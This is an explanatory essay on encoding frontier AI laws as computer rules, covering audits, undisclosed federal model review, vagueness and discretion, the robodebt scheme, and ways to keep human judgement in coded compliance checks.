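California's SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors for AI. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company over harm from its AI. The criteria for approving auditors are due by May 1, 2027. Defeasible logic offers several ways to encode the effect of an audit, but most of them are wrong:

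| Encoding | Effect |
|---|---|
| `audited → ¬liable` | An audit always protects the company |
| `audited ⇒ ¬liable` | An audit protects the company unless a stronger rule applies |
| `audited ⇝ ¬liable` | An audit can block a finding of liability |
| `audited → audit_relevant` | The court may take the audit into account |

The first encoding makes the audit conclusive. The next two give it a fixed weight that is not in the quoted words. An audit that found serious problems might help the person suing. Only the last encoding matches the quoted words, and it leaves `liable*` for the court to decide. A program can remind the company to keep its audit report, but it cannot calculate how much protection the report will give. By contrast, a coder could use a defeasible rule for the EU's harmonised standards, because following such a standard creates a legal presumption of conformity.

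### Federal review on unpublished terms

The US government's review of new models is harder to encode because part of the rule is not public. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But it also reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (November 2026).

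A coder can record the 30-day period and the disclaimer. A government order can be an input, like the European Commission's decision to designate a model. If the Commerce Department orders a developer to withdraw a model, the developer must withdraw it. But a coder who doesn't know which models the government will examine, or which results will lead it to intervene, cannot write those conditions as rules. Guessing them from two or three cases would produce rules that nobody had adopted.

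The checker needs a separate result, such as "terms not published", for cases where the government has not published its criteria. "No rule found" could suggest that the developer is free to release its model, and "undetermined" could send the developer's staff looking for a missing fact about the model when they need the criteria. Without the criteria, nobody outside the review can check whether the government treats two developers alike.

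## Whether legal meaning and discretion survive formalisation

A coder cannot encode criteria that a government keeps secret. Published rules can also be hard to encode, because readers can disagree about what a duty to take "appropriate" precautions requires. Critics of rules as code argue that turning such words into code changes the law, even if the coders only want to explain it. The strength of this criticism depends partly on why the text leaves a question open.

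### Ambiguity, open texture and discretion

Three imaginary provisions of the State X Act leave different kinds of question open:

| Type | Provision | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "A developer shall test models and tools that can write malware." | Must it test all its models, or only those that can write malware? |
| Open texture | "A developer shall publish its framework before it releases a model." | Is a trial with 20 outside researchers a release? |
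| Discretion | "The Office may extend the deadline by up to 30 days." | Will the Office extend it for this developer? |

An ambiguous sentence has a few distinct meanings, and a drafter can usually pick one by rewriting it. Open texture, which is uncertainty about whether a term covers a particular case, is harder to remove. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated it with a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a family car, but people can disagree about a child's tricycle or a tank that a town wants to install as a war memorial.

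In *On Rules as Code, Legislative Drafting, and Discretion*, Soni and Adithya (2025) discussed this example with Matthew Waddington, who drafts legislation in Jersey and leads a project there on computer-readable law. He sees vagueness as a scale, with numbers at one end, "reasonable" at the other, and words such as "vehicle" and "farmer" in between. Longer definitions do not solve the problem of vagueness, because each one introduces more undefined words.

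Discretion is a choice between lawful options. If a rule says the Office "may" grant an extension, the Office can also refuse it. A court can review whether the Office used its power properly, but does not normally make the choice itself.

The categories can overlap. "Appropriate" has open texture, and legislatures often choose it to leave room for judgement. Ambiguity can be deliberate too. In a 2022 keynote published by COHUBICOL, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt gave an example from the GDPR. One article treats the reuse of personal data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collection. Another lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible. Either article might override the other, or a decision-maker might have to combine them. Hildebrandt suspected that the drafters had overlooked the problem, but noted that laws are often compromises,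 and that the GDPR might not have passed if the negotiators had had to settle every such question.

A coder can list the readings of an ambiguous sentence, but not every future case in which it might be unclear whether the word "release" applies. A program's prediction of how the Office will use its discretion also does not establish what the Office decides.

### Why a legislature may choose "appropriate"

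Suppose that in 2024 State X had required developers to train their models to refuse requests for malware. If attackers later found an easy way around such refusals, a developer could follow the rule without protecting anyone, while one that had switched to a better safeguard would be breaking it. A duty to have "appropriate safeguards" avoids both results, and the legislature does not have to amend it whenever the technology changes.

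The EU took this approach when it banned certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images if the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. Under Recital 12 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The recital lists examples of what measures "could include", such as refusal training, content filters and usage restrictions. As methods improve, providers must do more to meet the same standard. A coder who turned the list into a checklist would make every example compulsory and fix the standard at the state of the art in July 2026.

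Legislatures also use broad terms to allow for cases they cannot foresee. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, describes a Belgian rule that lets migrants apply for a residence permit from within the country in "exceptional circumstances". The legislature chose not to list these circumstances so that officials could accept ones it had not thought of.

Replacing a broad standard with a number can defeat the standard's purpose. Smuha also describes a case in which a public authority rejected an application for protection from indiscriminate violence in armed conflict, based only on the ratio of casualties to the area's population. The EU's Court of Justice warned that relying on such a figure could deny protection to people who need it. No algorithm was involved, but a coder looking for something to compute could easily make the same mistake.

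Broad standards also have drawbacks, because a developer may not know until after release whether a regulator will accept its safeguards, and two regulators may disagree. Waddington uses a welfare benefit to illustrate the trade-off. Paying the same amount to every family with four children is unfair to some of them, but assessing each family separately would take too long, and different officials would reach different results. For AI, a fixed number works better for a reporting deadline than for safeguards, which may become outdated within months.

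### The objection that code fixes one reading too early

After a legislature enacts a text, other people interpret it and apply it to particular cases, and a court has the last word. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that code combines these steps, because whoever writes a rule in code also decides how it will apply. The coder would therefore have to foresee every situation. If the system allows appeals against "unreasonable" results to cover what the coder missed, the rule becomes vague again.

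This gets worse over time. Hildebrandt argues in her *Introductory Address* (2023) that the meaning of ordinary language keeps changing, while computer code stays as it was written. A court can apply an old statute to a new technology, but a program will keep applying the old reading until somebody updates it.

McBride and Diver (2024), in *Research Study on Computational Law*, explain why these critics value the gap between a rule and its application. Written law separates the people who make a rule from those who read it, often by many years, so readers have to interpret it. Under the rule of law, an independent court settles their disagreements and can reject the government's reading. If nobody could dispute what a rule meant, citizens would lose this protection.

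Waddington replies that a coder can represent the logical structure of a law without deciding what its words mean. Suppose a law requires anyone who keeps a dog at home to display a notice that people can read from the street. A person has to decide whether the animal is a dog, whether it lives there and whether the notice is readable. The program only works out what follows from those answers. Waddington (2025), in *Issues with the use and coding of “may” in Commonwealth legislation*, calls these decisions "human input points" and wants software to guide people from one to the next. He therefore rejects the common view that only precise, prescriptive laws are suitable for coding.

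This answer works well for words such as "appropriate", but less well for disputes about structure. In Hildebrandt's GDPR example, people disagree about which article prevails, so a coder who ranks the articles takes a side. New York's incident-reporting law raises a similar problem because its "or" could create one deadline or two.

Hildebrandt's objection is much stronger against programs that enforce their conclusions automatically than against programs that only give advice. Waddington contrasts car software that displays the speed limit with software that stops the car from exceeding it. A driver can ignore a wrong limit on a display. Similarly, a compliance checker that advises a developer's lawyers can leave open what "appropriate" means, but software that must allow or block an AI agent's action within milliseconds has to settle the question itself, unless it pauses to ask a person.

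### The objection that coders become interpreters

In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver argues that coders can gain powers that belong to courts when they choose what the law means and where a person can override the program. They may also hide their choice of meaning, because users of an official-looking program can easily mistake one interpretation for the law itself.

Diver cites a report by the Child Poverty Action Group on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that people claim online. The group found that the digital system's rules differed from the legislation, and that the system left staff little room to correct the results, for example by accepting an early claim when fairness required it. The group concluded that better design of the system could have avoided some of these problems.

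The Dutch tax authority adopted a harsh reading of the law on childcare allowances. The law required people to repay "the entire amount of the recovery" when a review found that they owed money. According to Smuha, the authority took this to mean that parents who could not prove their childcare hours or their own contribution had to repay the allowance for the whole year, even if they had acted in good faith. Officials can therefore adopt a rigid reading without help from a coder, although software makes it easier to apply that reading to everyone.

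### Robodebt

Australia's "robodebt" scheme applied a legal error on a large scale. It used data matching to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The welfare a person was due depended on their income in each fortnight, but the scheme estimated fortnightly income by averaging income over a longer period.

Averaging income over a year can produce a false debt. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the next 13. The student's income averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, a calculation using the average would show an overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight on the benefit, or A$2,600 in all. The student owes nothing, because they had no income in those fortnights.

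According to *Comments on Cracking The Code* (Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues, 2020), the government began sending demands for repayment in December 2016 and tried to make recipients prove that they owed nothing. After a legal challenge, it conceded in December 2019 that this way of establishing debts was invalid. Reports in 2020 indicated that it would have to refund more than 400,000 debts, worth about A$550 million.

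Barnes and colleagues point out that robodebt was not a rules-as-code project. It also had little to do with vague language, since a person's fortnightly income is a number. The main errors were replacing a missing fact with an estimate and putting the burden of proof on welfare recipients. A faithful encoding of the income test would have required each fortnight's income and returned "undetermined" without it. Waddington sees the same danger when coders replace the legal text with an approximation and expect a judge to correct the results later.

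The case still supports Diver's objection, because the scheme's designers made a legal choice that affected hundreds of thousands of people, and the government took three years to admit the error. A caseworker who misread the same rule could have harmed only the people whose files they handled.

### How well the replies work for frontier AI

In *Rules as code, the rule of law*, Crawford replies that Hildebrandt and Diver compare code with an idealised picture of law. Much legislation already consists of detailed if-then provisions that leave little room for discretion. Few people read statutes critically, because there are too many and they are too complicated. People instead learn about the law from government websites and automated tools, whose designers already have to interpret it. Crawford and her colleague Janina Boughey found dozens of these tools in Australia and the United Kingdom.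 The public is likely to treat their answers as the law, even though the answers often have little legal weight. Disclaimers can correct this impression, but a tool that nobody can rely on is not very useful. Crawford therefore argues that writing more code-like legislation could make the tools more accurate.

Frontier AI law fits this argument only in part. Its definitions of a covered developer and its reporting deadlines have a detailed if-then structure. But people must judge 17 of the 23 inputs to the incident-reporting rules, and the duties to manage risk rely even more on broad terms.

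The parties also differ from those in Crawford's examples. A frontier developer can hire many lawyers, whereas a welfare claimant may have none. The developer's own staff or a supplier would probably write its compliance rules, and either would have a reason to choose a lenient reading. A mistake might also stay hidden, because nobody outside the company is notified when its checker wrongly clears a model for release. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, received letters that they could challenge.

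The best response to the problem of interpretive power is to record each choice. In Law School Policy Review's *LSPR's Panel Discussion on 'Rules as Code'*, the software developer Hamish Fraser described coding New Zealand's reporting rules for drinking-water suppliers. The rules were fairly prescriptive, but they contradicted one another in places, and his team had to decide what they meant. The team produced a coded version of the rules and a record of every such decision. A regulator could require such a record from AI developers that rely on automated checks. Auditors could then dispute specific decisions, though the record would not make those decisions correct.

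Guido Governatori, who was on the same panel, would go further and have governments publish one authoritative coded version, to which companies could add their own interpretations. This would make it harder for a company to present a convenient reading as neutral. Barnes and colleagues object that code cannot have authoritative status without taking over the role of the courts. They think coded rules could serve as an aid to administration or as an official example. When an example in a statute conflicts with the rule it illustrates, the rule prevails.

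Waddington prefers a status for coded law like that of official explanatory notes, which seems the most workable choice for frontier AI. California could publish a coded version of SB 53, and courts could still reject it. But courts have had little time to interpret the new state laws, so lawyers and companies might give an early official version more weight than its status deserves. The coded version should therefore leave disputed points open.

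### Influence without legal effect

Code can also affect a law before it is enacted. In her 2023 address, Hildebrandt argues that drafting a law in code can change the wording of the official text, even if the code has no legal force. Diver describes this as an effect "by the back door". If a government wants laws that are easy to code, officials may favour policies they can express in precise rules and neglect others.

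Denmark encourages lawmakers to use simple rules and clear terms so that public bodies can automate more decisions. The equivalent in AI policy would be to regulate what appears in computer logs, such as the amount of computation used in training, while neglecting whether safeguards work.

Waddington replies that coding can expose mistakes while legislators still have time to correct them. His example is a British law on anti-social behaviour, in which the grounds for appealing against a notice do not match the conditions for issuing one. A drafter who had to connect the two in a logical structure would probably have seen the mismatch. He also thinks legislators should openly decide how much judgement each provision requires, instead of leaving coders to decide this later.

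Both sides are partly right. Checking the logic of a draft is useful, and it need not make the policy more rigid if drafters can keep broad terms. Hildebrandt's concern about political compromises is harder to answer, because negotiators may have to resolve something they had agreed to leave open once a program reveals the ambiguity. Legislators should be free to keep ambiguous wording even after the program flags it. The pressure towards countable rules also exists without code. For example, compute thresholds appeal to legislators because companies and regulators can apply them easily.

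### Five ways to keep judgement in a model

Suppose State X adds this duty: "A large developer shall have appropriate safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a new model." A large developer is about to release a model that can write malware. Its safeguards match those of its main competitors, but outside testers got past them in 12 of 200 attempts, or 6%. The developer's safety officer considers the safeguards appropriate, but neither the Office nor a court has assessed them.

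| Technique | What the program stores | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Human-decided term | `appropriate*`, with the person who may answer | A request for a decision, then that person's answer |
| Several readings | A separate rule for each interpretation | The duty is met under one reading and breached under another |
| "Undetermined" verdict | A third value besides true and false | Nobody with legal authority has settled the question |
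| Weighed factors | Relevant factors and past decisions | How this case compares with earlier ones |
| Named decision-makers | Who may decide, and whose decision prevails | The safety officer approves, but the Office has not decided |

The first technique is the simplest. The coder writes one rule and leaves its main question to a person:

```
g1: large, release  ⇒O  appropriate*
```

The drawback is that people still have to make all the difficult judgments. If the company's safety officer supplies the answer, a verdict of "met" means only that the company approves of its own safeguards. The report should therefore name the person who answered and give their reasons and evidence.

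The program also needs to establish that somebody made a decision. Barnes and colleagues describe an Australian taxpayer who received a letter in 2014 offering to settle his debt for A$839,115.43, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later claimed about A$335,000 more in interest. An official had entered data into a template and had not read the resulting letter before it went out. Most of the judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest, because nobody had reached that conclusion in their own mind. A ticked box in a compliance system could likewise record a decision that nobody made. Smuha adds that officials with heavy workloads may hesitate to depart from a computer's suggestion, so the program should not fill in an answer for them to approve.

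The second technique is to store several readings of a term, as LegalRuleML allows. "Appropriate" might mean that safeguards match good industry practice, or that they reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The developer may pass the first test and fail the second, depending on how much harm the 12 successful attempts could cause. If every reading gives the same result, the developer can act without deciding which reading is correct.

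This method becomes unwieldy in a long law, because ten terms with three readings each produce 59,049 combinations. Smuha also points out that coders cannot foresee every situation, so a court may adopt a reading that nobody stored. A developer could quote only the reading that suits it. A report should show all the results and identify any official guidance that supports one of them.

An "undetermined" verdict discloses uncertainty that a guess would hide, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. If a checker returned this verdict for every important safety duty, its users would soon get annoyed and might start treating the verdict as a pass. The checker should show whether a fact, a judgement or a settled interpretation is missing, because different people have to supply each. The developer can run more tests to obtain a fact, but may have to wait years for a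 court ruling to settle an interpretation.

Weighing listed factors can make the judgement more systematic. The GDPR's five factors for reusing data include the link between the old and new purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the people concerned. The law does not assign numbers to these factors, and if a coder does, the outcome can depend on the numbers chosen. Suppose the developer's safeguards score 9 out of 10 for matching industry practice and 4 for resisting attacks, and the pass mark is 6. They pass with 6.5 if the two scores count equally, but fail with 5.5 if resistance to attacks counts for 70%.

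Learning the weights from data does not necessarily solve this. Idaho used a statistical system to set care budgets for disabled adults. Smuha reports that the system reduced a person's budget by $5,715 if they needed help with eating, although this need should have increased the budget.

A safer method compares the new case with past decisions instead of using weights. Suppose the Office has already rejected the safeguards of a less dangerous model, which testers got past in only 5% of attempts. The present case is worse on both danger and the success rate of attacks, so if those are the only relevant factors, a consistent Office would reject these safeguards too. If the new model were less dangerous but easier to attack, the earlier decision would not settle the matter. The developer might also point to a factor missing from the earlier case, such as identity checks on its users. The method's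 main drawback is that it needs published decisions, which regulators of frontier AI have had little time to produce.

The last technique follows Waddington's advice to ask in whose opinion something must be reasonable. If the State X Act lets the Office decide whether safeguards are appropriate, subject to appeal to a court, the coder can write:

```
n1: office_accepts  ⇒   appropriate
n2: office_rejects  ⇒  ¬appropriate
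n3: court_accepts   ⇒   appropriate
n4: court_rejects   ⇒  ¬appropriate

n3 > n2        n4 > n1
```

None of these rules uses the safety officer's opinion, so the program can record it but cannot conclude from it that the safeguards are appropriate. Because neither the Office nor a court has decided the question, the program proves neither `appropriate` nor its opposite.

These rules fit only if the Act gives the Office that power. If the Act simply requires "appropriate safeguards", the Office may express an opinion, but a court can decide the question for itself. Adding n1 and n2 would turn "appropriate" into "appropriate in the Office's opinion" and give the Office a power the legislature had not granted. For the same reason, a coder should not make the safety officer's approval sufficient just because the officer uses the program.

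For this clause, the most useful combination is to have a named person decide the term and to return a verdict of "undetermined" until they do. Stored readings and past decisions can help that person decide, but a numerical score would make the clause look more precise than it is.

### When the law declares two rules equivalent

A legislature can also let an authority decide that following one instrument satisfies another. Whether it does then no longer depends on the first rule being logically at least as strict as the second.

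Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system or a general-purpose model conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that it also meets the Act's corresponding requirements. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so a provider that follows a standard that covers only record-keeping gains no presumption about human oversight.

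With S for a standard and Q for a requirement of the Act, a coder can write the presumption as a defeasible rule:

```
p1: listed(S), covers(S, Q), conforms(S)   ⇒   meets(Q)
p2: shown_otherwise*(Q)                    ⇒  ¬meets(Q)

p2 > p1
```

If an authority shows that the system does not meet the requirement, p2 defeats the presumption. A provider that ignores the standard may still comply with the Act, but it has to show this another way. This is true even if its own methods are stricter than the standard, because the presumption depends on the published reference, not on a comparison of the two texts.

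Standards can make "appropriate" more precise, for example by specifying tests and acceptable results. The people who write them are therefore interpreting the law, much as Diver's coders do. Unlike the coders' work, standards have a defined legal effect, which the legislature gave them through a public process, and authorities can still challenge them. Standards also take time to write, and the Digital Omnibus cites their delay as one reason complying with the AI Act became more burdensome than the EU expected.

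The Omnibus also deals with overlap between the AI Act and EU product-safety laws. Under recital 5, the Commission should be able to limit a requirement of the Act for particular products if another law gives equivalent protection. It must specify the products, the requirements and the conditions. A checker should therefore apply the requirement in full until the Commission limits it, even if a coder believes the two laws already offer the same protection.

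California's deference clause, by contrast, lets a developer opt for a designated federal incident-reporting rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the Office of Emergency Services chooses which federal rules qualify. These can include guidance documents but must be "substantially similar" to SB 53's own standards or stricter.

Two imaginary federal reporting rules show how this can differ from a logical comparison. California's ordinary deadline is 15 days, and in both cases the developer reports to a federal agency on time but does not report to California:

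| Federal deadline | Has California designated the rule, and has the developer declared that it will follow it? | Has the developer met its duty in California? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | No | No, because it still owes California a report |
| 16 days | Yes | Yes, even if it reported on day 16 |

A program that compared only the deadlines would misjudge both federal rules. The first has an earlier deadline, but nobody has given it legal effect in California. The second rule's deadline is slightly later, but in this example the Office of Emergency Services has accepted the rule as substantially similar.

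The European and Californian clauses also need different rules in a checker. In Europe, providers may ignore a harmonised standard, but in California, a developer that has opted for a federal rule breaks state law if it doesn't follow that rule. Storing both arrangements as "equivalent" would lose this difference.

"Substantially similar" is a vague phrase, but SB 53 names the body that applies it, so the checker does not have to measure similarity.
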